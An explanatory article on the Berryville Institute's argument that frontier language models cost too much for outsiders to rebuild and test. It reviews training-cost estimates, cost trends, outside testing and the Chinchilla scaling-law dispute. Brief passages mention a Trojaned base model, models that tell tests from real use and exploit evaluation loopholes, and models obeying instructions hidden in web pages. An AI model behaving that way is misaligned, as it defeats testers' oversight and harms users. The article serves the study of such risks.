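# Reproducibility economics: the risk that only a few firms can build, or rebuild, a frontier language model

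## The Berryville Institute's argument

Reproducibility economics is a security risk that arises when a large language model costs so much to build that almost nobody can rebuild it to test it. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small non-profit think tank in Virginia, ranked this risk among the ten most important in a January 2024 report. Large language models underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many firms now build products on them. BIML estimates that a leading model costs about $100 million to train. Only a few companies can afford that, so everyone else has to rely on what those companies say about how the models came to behave as they do.

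### How developers build a large language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program that computes its output from a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training. The training software has the network predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the piece that really follows, and shifts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times with different stretches of text. Gary McGraw, BIML's co-founder, reduced the procedure to "when you see an A, say B" in a 2024 interview with Rik Farrow for USENIX, an association of computing professionals. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because each passage already contains the answer, so developers could scrape the internet and use what they found.

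A training run is the single long computation that turns the data into a model. Engineers call this work compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Graphics chips (GPUs) do most of the work and account for most of the cost. McGraw told Farrow that the cost of a leading model is "almost all running computers".

Two cheaper stages follow. In fine-tuning, people supply example inputs with the outputs they want, and further training adjusts the weights to make those outputs more likely. In prompt engineering, the developer writes standing instructions that steer the finished model in conversation without further training.

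A foundation model is a large general model on which other firms build their own applications, and a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Many firms build on somebody else's model, mostly because of the price of training their own. McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024), in *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off*, call training an LLM from scratch "prohibitively expensive for non-billionaires". Most organisations have neither the money nor the data, so they adapt a finished foundation model.

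### BIML and architectural risk analysis

McGraw worked on neural networks during his doctorate in computer science and cognitive science. He then moved into software security, where he spent more than twenty years at the firm Cigital and wrote several of the field's early books. He founded BIML in 2019 with Harold Figueroa, who had run a machine intelligence laboratory at an intelligence contractor; Richie Bonett, an engineer at Verisign; and Katie McMahon, a former vice-president of the music-recognition company Shazam. The four wrote the 2024 report. McGraw describes the institute as a modest operation whose members meet on Fridays to discuss scientific papers and occasionally publish something longer under a free licence.

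BIML's method is architectural risk analysis, which means reviewing each part of a system's design for what could go wrong. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) contrast it with the 1990s habit that security people nicknamed "penetrate and patch". Hackers broke into a program, the press covered the break-in, the maker fixed that one bug, and the cycle began again with the next. An architectural analyst tries to find problems before hackers exploit them by examining design choices instead of single lines of code. BIML mentions that the result is also called a "threat model".

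For the 2020 report, the group divided a generic machine learning system into nine components, ranging from raw data in the world, through dataset assembly, the learning algorithm and evaluation, to the finished model with its inputs and outputs. It then listed 78 risks, component by component. Some require an attacker, such as a person who plants misleading examples in the training data, while others are flaws that well-meaning engineers introduce. The group counts both as security risks because, it argues, nobody can secure an unreliable and fragile system. For this reason, its list of security risks includes a question of scientific method, whether anyone can repeat a result.

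### The 2020 entry: sloppy reporting

"Reproducibility" ranked seventh in the 2020 top ten. McGraw and colleagues complained that machine learning researchers reported their work carelessly and left out critical details, so readers who tried to repeat a result often failed. Even the same training process could produce dramatically different results on a different GPU with identical specifications. Academics also often adjusted their own system until it beat the older "baseline" method, without giving the baseline the same attention, so an idea could look like an improvement when it wasn't. The security risk was overconfidence, because people would rely on a system to perform as its makers had described without noticing that the description was wrong.

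Nothing in that entry concerns money. Its suggested remedies are for researchers to publish the missing details, test the baseline fairly, and repeat the run on several machines and report how much the results differ. Elsewhere in the same report, the authors noted with approval that researchers were beginning to release all of their code and data.

### The 2024 report and the black box

Four years later, the group applied the same analysis to LLMs. The new report lists 81 risks and a new top ten. Recursive pollution ranks first. It is the danger that errors made by current models end up on the internet and then in the training data of later models. McGraw ranks data debt close behind, meaning the errors and poisoned data that developers take in with datasets too large to check.

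The authors attribute 23 of the 81 risks to the "black box", the part of an LLM that the vendor builds and keeps closed. In the report's summary, which jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024) quotes at length, they call managing these risks the biggest challenge in using LLMs securely. McGraw explained the change since 2020 in Decipher's *Q&A*, an interview with a security news site. When the group applied its nine-component diagram to LLMs, it found that four of the components were now inside the black box. A firm that trained its own system in 2020 chose the training data, decided how to divide them, and judged when the training was done, but a firm that rents a foundation model gets one for which the vendor has already made these choices.

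"Reproducibility economics" belongs to this second list. The added word "economics" marks the difference from 2020, since the obstacle is now the price of a training run. McGraw does not use the label in his interview with Farrow, but he explains the reasoning there at some length. This account of the argument draws on that interview and BIML's press release.

The change matters because repeating an experiment takes both a recipe and the means to carry it out. In 2020 researchers usually lacked the recipe. Recipes are nearly free to copy, so an author could fix the problem by writing a better paper, and any reader with suitable hardware could then test the result. But if a vendor now published all the training data, settings and code for its leading model, a university laboratory would know exactly how to build the model and would still need $100 million to do it.

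If chance and hardware can change a result, a fair comparison of two versions of a model needs more than one run of each, which raises the cost further. Three runs of each version would cost $600 million at McGraw's price of $100 million per run.

The leading companies have also become more secretive, so outsiders often lack both the technical details and the resources to build a frontier model. McGraw told Farrow that OpenAI used to publish figures on the design of its models but stopped with GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Companies could disclose these details again, but that would not change the price of a training run.

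### McGraw's reasoning, step by step

Laid out in order, the argument of the interview runs as follows.

1. Larger models trained on more data perform better, so a model that is to compete with the best must be very large.
2. A training run at that size costs around $100 million, and only organisations "with very deep pockets" can consider one.
3. To test a hypothesis about why a model turned out as it did, a researcher has to train at least two models that differ in the one respect at issue, and compare them.
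4. At this price outsiders cannot make the comparison.
5. The companies that could afford it have little reason to. Once a model works, a second one built only for comparison is money lost, so they ship the first.
6. Therefore nobody makes the comparison, and explanations of why a leading model behaves as it does go untested.

McGraw himself is blunter, saying "We can't just build two LLMs to compare". He puts the price at "over a hundred million dollars", though $63 million and $65 million also come up in the conversation.

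He wants to compare models trained on different datasets, and models that differ only in size. He also wants to know what happens when developers clean the data before training. That question bears directly on security, because BIML regards poisoned and false training data as one of the most serious risks. The obvious test is to train one model on the raw scraped data and an otherwise identical model on a cleaned copy. McGraw and colleagues wrote in July 2024 that nobody had yet built a foundation model on completely clean data.

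Experimenting on small models costs less, but McGraw objects that the interesting abilities appeared "somewhere between GPT2 and GPT4", two OpenAI models of very different size, and that nobody knows where. If he is right, an experiment on a small model may not show what the same change would do to a large one.

The fifth step is the least secure. McGraw qualifies his account of what happened at OpenAI with "as far as I can tell", and the step is a guess about motives. A company planning its next model has a commercial reason to find out which data improved the last one, so it probably does run experiments, at least on smaller models. Weakening this step does little harm to the conclusion, however, because customers are no better informed if companies run such comparisons but keep the results private.

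All of McGraw's examples concern why a model turned out the way it did. A customer who wants to know whether a model reveals personal data, or how often it gets drug doses wrong, is asking about the behaviour of a model that already exists. Answering that does not obviously require building a second one. To conclude that nobody can check a model because nobody can rebuild it, BIML must also assume that tests on the finished model are not enough.

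McGraw does hold that view, and he takes it from software security, where practitioners learned that "you cannot pen test your way to security". Penetration testers, who attack a system to find its weak points, can show that a flaw exists, but when they find none, they have learned only that their particular attacks failed. McGraw scorns the idea that a company can try a list of known attacks on a new model and then declare it secure. The institute has since extended the complaint to standardised tests. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), the announcement of a paper of that name, argues that benchmarks do not measure the security of an AI system and that developers should instead clean up their training data and adopt sound engineering processes.

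### Why BIML counts this as a risk to users

A company that builds a product on a foundation model inherits its vendor's decisions about which websites to scrape and how much to filter the data. In Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), McGraw says that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta make these risk decisions "on your behalf without you even knowing what the risks are". BIML's press release, reprinted in full in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), describes such customers as "blindly trusting" their vendors. Building a model in-house instead would cost $100 million. Customers could switch to a competitor, but BIML considers that choice close to guesswork because they have no useful measures for comparing foundation models.

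Fine-tuning does not restore control, because it starts from weights the vendor has already set. The 2020 report warned that a base model may be a Trojan, with hidden behaviour that the firm adapting it does not expect.

Rebuilding is useful in ordinary software security as well as in science. McGraw and colleagues describe a practice engineers call forensic readiness, in which careful software makers keep the source code and tools for every version they release. If somebody later discovers a vulnerability, the makers can re-create the faulty version and look for the cause. This is cheap for most programs. For an LLM, the counterpart of the source code is the training data, and re-creating an old version means another training run. A customer who finds that a model behaves dangerously under some odd condition cannot trace the fault this way, and a vendor could do so only at great expense.

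Repairs incur the same cost. In the 2020 report, McGraw and colleagues consider a person who uses European privacy law to demand the deletion of personal data from a trained model. Traces of the data are spread through the weights, so the straightforward remedy is to remove the records from the dataset and retrain from scratch, which the authors call "expensive and often infeasible". They wrote that about machine learning in general, when most systems were far smaller than the models of 2024.

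### The remedy: a list of ingredients

BIML calls for regulation, which McGraw admits is an odd position for him. He wants the makers of foundation models to be regulated before the firms that use them. In a passage of the 2024 report that Dark Reading quotes, BIML wrote that the makers "should be held accountable for the risks they have brought into the world", and that it is folly to control how people use the models while leaving their design alone. For each of the 23 black-box risks, the report gives regulators a suggestion for managing the risk, or at least for opening the black box.

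The proposal mainly calls for vendors to disclose what went into a model and how it was fine-tuned, which McGraw compares to the label on a can of food. Customers could then object to particular sources, and he names the forums Reddit and 4chan as two worth questioning. In Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*, he asks for a list of exactly what vendors scraped off the internet and says they don't provide even that.

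A label of this kind would reduce secrecy considerably. Researchers could search the listed data for poison or private records, and buyers could reject a model because of its sources. When Farrow asked whether labelling the data would help, McGraw replied that it would give people some idea of "what the machine became" but would not explain how the model works. Even if a regulator forced a vendor to publish the complete recipe, comparing two full-size models, the test McGraw says the field cannot afford, would cost as much as before.

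## What it costs to build a frontier model, and to build it again

BIML's argument puts a single price, about $100 million, on building a leading model. The real price depends on what the builder is trying to do, and four tasks are worth pricing separately:

- A rerun repeats a particular training run with the same data, code and settings. The team needs the complete recipe but does no new research.
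- An independent rebuild produces a model of similar size and design that performs as well as the original, using the second team's own data or code.
- Matching an older frontier model means reaching the performance that the best models had a year or more ago, by any method, including methods that did not exist then.
- Matching today's frontier means training a model as capable as the best ones now in existence.

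McGraw's comparison takes a pair of training runs, and its price depends on which model the researcher chooses to study.

### Pricing a training run

To estimate the computing work in a run, engineers start from the number of parameters (another name for weights) and the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words that make up the training text:

compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

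The six comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which brings the total to six operations. Two more steps turn operations into money:

chip-hours = compute ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

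cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves, since chips spend part of a run waiting for data. Denain and Wu (2026) use this method with a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI.

Meta published enough about Llama 2, its open-weight model family of July 2023, to test the formula. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the largest model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Six times 70 billion times 2 trillion is 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Nvidia's A100 chip performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, so the run would take about 750,000 chip-hours at full speed. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours, which implies a utilisation of about 43%. At $2 per chip-hour,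 the run would cost about $3.4 million.

In McGraw's interview, Farrow mentions 1.7 million GPU-hours for a 70-billion-parameter model. McGraw replies that this was PaLM 2, a smaller model from Google, but both numbers match Meta's Llama 2. The mistake matters little for his argument, because Llama 2 was well behind the frontier. Touvron and colleagues report that it scored 68.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 86.4 for GPT-4, and 29.9 on HumanEval, a programming test, against 67.0.

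Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same calculation for GPT-4 with confirmed inputs. McGraw said his figures of $63 million and 1.4 trillion parameters came from "fishing around a lot". In the interview he also used 1.4 trillion for the model's "data points", although parameters and data are separate terms in the formula. His $100 million figure comes from a Wall Street Journal article by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Fortune (2024) noted that outside reports of GPT-4's size ranged from 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the training cost at "more than" $100 million.

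### The rising price of the frontier

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public cost estimates. It covers models released through 2023 that were among the ten largest by training compute at release, and estimates the cost of each model's final training run in two ways.

Their preferred method starts from the purchase price of the chips, servers and network. They assume that this hardware loses about 28% of its value each year because better chips keep arriving. The cost of a training run is the value the hardware loses while it is in use, plus the electricity. On average, 44% of that cost goes on the AI chips, 29% on the rest of the servers, 17% on the network and 9% on energy. The other method multiplies chip-hours by cloud rental prices, and its results are about twice as high on average.

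Cottier and colleagues estimate, by their preferred method, that the final training run cost $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Costs at the frontier grew 2.4 times a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices give nearly the same rate, 2.5 times a year. The growth rate is much more certain than the cost of any one model, which they think could be off by a factor of three or four. For GPT-4, their 90% range would run from about $12 million to $160 million.

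Growth at this rate quickly shrinks what a fixed budget can do. Suppose a laboratory has just enough money for one frontier run and its budget stays the same for three years:

| Yearly growth in cost | Price of a frontier run after three years | Share of it the old budget covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times (low end of interval) | 8 times as high | 12.5% |
| 2.4 times (central estimate) | 14 times as high | 7% |
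| 2.9 times (high end of interval) | 24 times as high | 4% |

At the central growth rate, GPT-4's $40 million would become about $550 million by the spring of 2026. More recent estimates are of the same order, so McGraw's $100 million is now too low for a frontier model. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the costliest run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, also put the cost of 2026 training programmes in the hundreds of millions and cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027, though they rely partly on a consultancy's web page.

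Some forecasts were much higher than these estimates. Fortune reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected models costing more than $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion by 2025. A new model does not always need a larger training run than the last. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5 also shows how uncertain cost estimates are when a developer keeps the details of a training run secret. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The high figures give a total of about $1.2 billion, and the low ones give about $130 million, which is still more than nearly any university can afford.

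These figures assume that the builder can rent the hardware or use it for something else afterwards. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the amount they attribute to the training run. A team that cannot rent a large enough cluster would first need to raise the money to buy one.

### What the final run leaves out

Before a company trains the final version of a model, it runs many smaller experiments, generates artificial training data, and trains models it never releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and on a guess about how the company spreads its research costs across years.

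Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The Chinese firms' budgets were far smaller, at $141 million and $216 million over roughly a year. These figures imply that each company spent about $30 million on the final runs of all its models in that period.

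Cottier and colleagues estimate a lower multiple for a single model, with its entire development taking 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final training run. The two estimates are compatible because a company's research budget also covers ideas that never reach a product.

A loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's prediction error during training, can also force engineers to return to an earlier saved copy and train again from there. *LLM360 K2* (2025), an account of training a fully open 65-billion-parameter model, attributes 165.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide to the main training and another 49.8 tonnes to loss spikes. It calculates these emissions from GPU-hours, so the spikes also added about 30% to the computing.

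Staff are the other large expense. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in most depth, salaries and shares for researchers and engineers made up 29% to 49% of development costs. McGraw's remark that the money goes almost entirely on running computers may be true of a training run, but it is not true of developing a model. Altman did not say which costs his figure for GPT-4 included, but if he counted all development costs, that could explain why it is so much higher than $40 million. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million, and staff would take the total past $100 million.

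A second team can avoid much of this expense because it already knows which settings worked. The best current estimate for a rerun comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model with 32 billion parameters and puts the cost of training at $2.75 million, at $2 per H100-hour. That figure covers training with a recipe the developers had already worked out and excludes the research behind it. Anyone who repeats the run can skip that research because the developers have published the recipe.

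An independent rebuild requires more trial and error. Meta's OPT-175B was an attempt to replicate GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The cloud company Lambda had estimated that training GPT-3 would cost over $4.6 million. Cottier and colleagues calculate from Meta's logbook that the main OPT-175B run took 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Meta's developers put the total at roughly twice that, so even with the failures and experiments they spent about $4 million.

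#### The unpaid cost of data

None of these estimates includes payment to the people who wrote the training text. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, calculate what it would cost to commission that text from scratch. They assume that people write 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The resulting rate, about $2 per thousand words, is deliberately low. At that rate, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing.

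Even so, across 64 models from 2016 to 2024, they put the cost of the text at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training. The ratio is 300 for GPT-4. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 it is 6,000, well above that range, partly because the model was so cheap to train.

Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers owe payment for training data, but almost no developer pays it. A team that reruns Olmo 3, for example, can download the published dataset for free. If courts or legislators required payment, far fewer firms could afford to build a frontier model. At three of the ten companies that Kandpal and Raffel examined, paying for one dataset would take more than a year's revenue.

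### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

The estimates so far are for models at a frontier that keeps advancing. The cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly, which is the main weakness in BIML's premise. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better training methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. Over three years, that is a reduction of about 23 times, so a $40 million run would cost less than $2 million even if chips had not improved. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate more cautiously that a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model for less than $10 million, even if the original run had cost tens of millions. They add that a determined state can always build last year's model.

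The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's training at 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and finished the main stage in less than two months. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of 2024. It scored 88.5 on MMLU, slightly above the 86.4 that Touvron and colleagues listed for the original GPT-4.

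The size of the model makes the reported cost plausible, though some observers doubted it could be so low. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts, so the formula should count only the 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, it gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, only four times the work of Llama 2 70B. A similar calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the number DeepSeek reported. Anyone can confirm the parameter count, because DeepSeek released the weights, but the amount of training text is the company's own figure.

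*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse despite using 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips. At $2 per GPU hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million, eleven times as much as DeepSeek-V3's.

However, $5.576 million is the price of a successful run by a team that already knew what to do. DeepSeek's engineers state that it excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment changes or removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes, which is very close to the comparison that McGraw says nobody can afford. DeepSeek ran such experiments and published some of the results.

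#### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between open-weight and closed models is a more direct measure of how long the leaders stay ahead. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months, so the gap has been short for some time but does not seem to be closing.

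The lag is longer in computer security. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave six to seven months in October 2026. A gap of a few months can still make a large difference on hard tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a government test of whether Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, could turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what code the target runs, while the best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

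The short lag shows that more than a handful of American companies can get close to the frontier. It is weak evidence that a university could, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and comes from a well-funded developer. Followers also learn from the leaders. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, to use in training. Training on another model's answers, called distillation, is a cheap way to reach similar performance, but the copy is a poor independent test of the original because it may inherit the same faults.

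### Where the premise holds

BIML's premise holds for today's frontier. One final run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, comparing two models costs twice that, and a newcomer would also have to pay for much of the research. But the number of developers who can spend $100 million is growing. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million on H100s at $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation. Epoch AI dates the first model trained with more than that much compute to February 2025 and projects about 30 by the start of 2027, although several of these may come from the same company.

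The cost of a rerun or an independent rebuild depends on the model. No one can rerun a current closed model at any price without its data and code, and even with them a rerun would cost as much as the original. By contrast, a researcher could train Olmo 3 twice, changing one thing between the runs, for about $5.5 million. That is too much for most university departments, but a national research programme or a medium-sized company could pay it.

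The premise does not hold for older frontier models. McGraw objected that small experiments would miss the interesting abilities, which he placed between GPT-2 and GPT-4. In early 2024, GPT-4 was at the frontier. By the end of that year, DeepSeek had trained a model that beat GPT-4's exam score, in a run costing less than $6 million, so a well-funded research group can now train models across the whole range McGraw wanted to study.

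## What outsiders can check without training the model again

BIML's second premise is that nobody can properly check a model that nobody can rebuild. Whether that is true depends on what the checker wants to know. If a hospital is considering a model to recommend drug doses, its pharmacists can ask the model questions to find out how often it gets a dose wrong. An engineer who wants to know which internal computations lead to the wrong dose needs the weights. If a researcher suspects that a batch of bad web pages in the training data caused the errors, the direct test is to train the model again without those pages. The premise is strongest for questions about causes in training, which are the questions McGraw asks.

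### Testing what a model does

A single query can disprove some claims about a model. If a vendor promises that its model never reveals personal data, one leaked address disproves it. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) accept existence proofs of this kind from closed models, meaning models that outsiders can reach only by sending text and reading the reply.

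Measuring an error rate takes more queries but still no training. Suppose the pharmacists ask 3,000 randomly chosen dosing questions and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. They can therefore be 95% confident that the model errs on fewer than about one in a thousand questions of that kind.

The result may no longer hold once the vendor changes the model. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Vendors also retire models. Blankvoort (2026) reports in *The benefits of open-source AI* that nearly a hundred papers had used Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, when OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue it.

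A closed product may also combine the language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, and a tester cannot tell which part produced an answer. This matters less to the hospital, which buys the whole product, than to a scientist comparing two models. But the hospital would want to know how confident the model is in each dose. Testers usually estimate this from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, which they can't see in a fully closed model. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute, because the number it writes may not match the probability it computed.

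None of these obstacles comes from the price of training. A vendor could remove most of them by keeping old versions available and letting researchers query the bare model. As far as Michaelov and colleagues know, no vendor both lets users choose an exact version and guarantees continued access to it.

But testing takes time and computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers who now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and security tests that are becoming unaffordable because they need so much computing. Models have also become harder to test. In the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. The pharmacists' 3,000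 questions are informative only if the model responds to them as it would to a real patient's case.

### BIML's reply to the testers

In its May 2026 paper "No Security Meter for AI", BIML argues that published test questions leak into training data and that most benchmarks measure a narrow skill. It cites UC Berkeley researchers who found ways to score almost perfectly on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task.

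The institute compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry focused on penetration tests and one common type of bug. Over the following decades, practitioners began reading source code, then reviewing designs, and eventually judging software makers by their development process. At a meeting of security specialists described in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026), McGraw made the related point that benchmarks tend to measure how well an AI system performs security tasks, not how secure the system is. A model could be excellent at finding flaws in software and still obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.

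BIML has a good case on security, because an error rate of one in a thousand is an average over ordinary questions, while an attacker searches for one question that works and asks it repeatedly. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, told the same meeting that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

However, this barely supports the claim that checking a model requires rebuilding it. A second training run would not produce a security meter either, and BIML says nothing will. The software security methods it admires all work on an existing program. For an LLM, the equivalent is access to the weights, the training data and the developer's records, so the argument supports disclosure more than retraining.

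Outsiders can check a lot with the weights alone. Anybody with the weights and enough hardware can keep a fixed version indefinitely, run it without the vendor's filters, and trace the computation behind an answer. Michaelov and colleagues judge closed models unusable for research that traces computation. They judge open-weight models sufficient for some of it, because some questions also require the data or the training code. The best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only a few months, so researchers can look inside models close to the frontier, but not inside the closed models that many customers use.

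### Explaining a training result: the scaling-law dispute

A long argument about model size is a good test of how far outsiders can get with claims about training. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more training text, because compute is roughly six times the product of the two. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied this choice at OpenAI with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, its prediction error on text held back from training, and found that the best model size follows a power law:

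best number of parameters ∝ compute^a

They put a at 0.73, which leaves the amount of training text to grow as compute^0.27. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and found that a was about 0.5. The two values lead to very different advice:

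| Increase in compute | Parameters, a = 0.73 | Tokens, a = 0.73 | Parameters, a = 0.5 | Tokens, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

Developers had meanwhile been building bigger models without much more text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their answer at full size by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute budget as Gopher and clearly outperformed it.

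The company published that comparison of two large models, the kind McGraw says nobody makes. But the same paper includes a sentence consistent with his view: "it is typically only feasible to train these large models once".

#### Errors read off a figure

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. For the third estimate they fitted an equation to the results of their runs:

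loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because no model can predict text with certainty. The next term shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows, and the last shrinks as the number of tokens, D, grows. For a given compute budget, the loss is lowest when moving a little compute from text to parameters lowers the parameter term by as much as it raises the token term. Solving for that point gives a = β ÷ (α + β).

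In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI wanted to check DeepMind's fitted scaling law, but DeepMind had not released the results of the individual training runs. They extracted the dots from a chart in DeepMind's paper and converted each dot's position into model size and compute, and its colour into loss. This gave them 240 usable data points.

Refitting the equation to these points gave an exponent of 0.51. The original confidence interval, from 0.454 to 0.455, was far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The published equation also implied an optimum of around 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. DeepMind's researchers confirmed the cause. They had averaged the errors instead of adding them, so their fitting software stopped too early. Rounding in the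 published numbers had made the fit look even worse.

The corrected estimate agreed with the other two, so the main finding still held. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a second check that, like the first, involved no model training. It used 115 points from a related chart and gave an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times as wide as the published one.

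#### Small runs that explained the disagreement

It remained unclear why OpenAI and DeepMind had reached different answers. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked it out with over 900 training runs, on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first copied the main features of Kaplan's set-up and obtained an exponent of 0.84 on one dataset, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting it to 0.73. Then they changed the procedure step by step:

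| Procedure | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the computing in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, and tune the other training settings to each model size | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a prediction. Leaving it out of the count understates the computing by about 10% in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest, which distorts the trend. Training begins with a warm-up, during which the software gradually raises the learning rate, the size of its adjustments to the weights. Kaplan's warm-up was so long that some small models reached their ideal stopping point before it ended. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the way the learning rate falls later in training mattered, but Porian and colleagues found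 that it made little difference.

Each of these experiments took between 1.5 × 10^20 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which would cost $250 to $480 at $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation. They probably cost more, because small models use chips less efficiently, but a university department could pay many times as much. The results also held at a larger scale. Porian and colleagues fitted their final law to runs of at most 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. For Chinchilla's budget, which was about 23,000 times larger, the law predicted a best model size within 15% of the one DeepMind had chosen.

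This history gives BIML some support. OpenAI's advice stood for two years, and the first correction came from another rich laboratory with larger runs. The explanation from small experiments came two years after that, when Porian and colleagues already knew which answer to aim for. They also measured only loss. They write that most of the abilities users care about do not appear in models this small, and that predicting those abilities from small experiments remains an open problem. McGraw's objection to small experiments therefore still applies to abilities, even though it fails for loss. Some uncertainty also remains at the frontier, where the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more.

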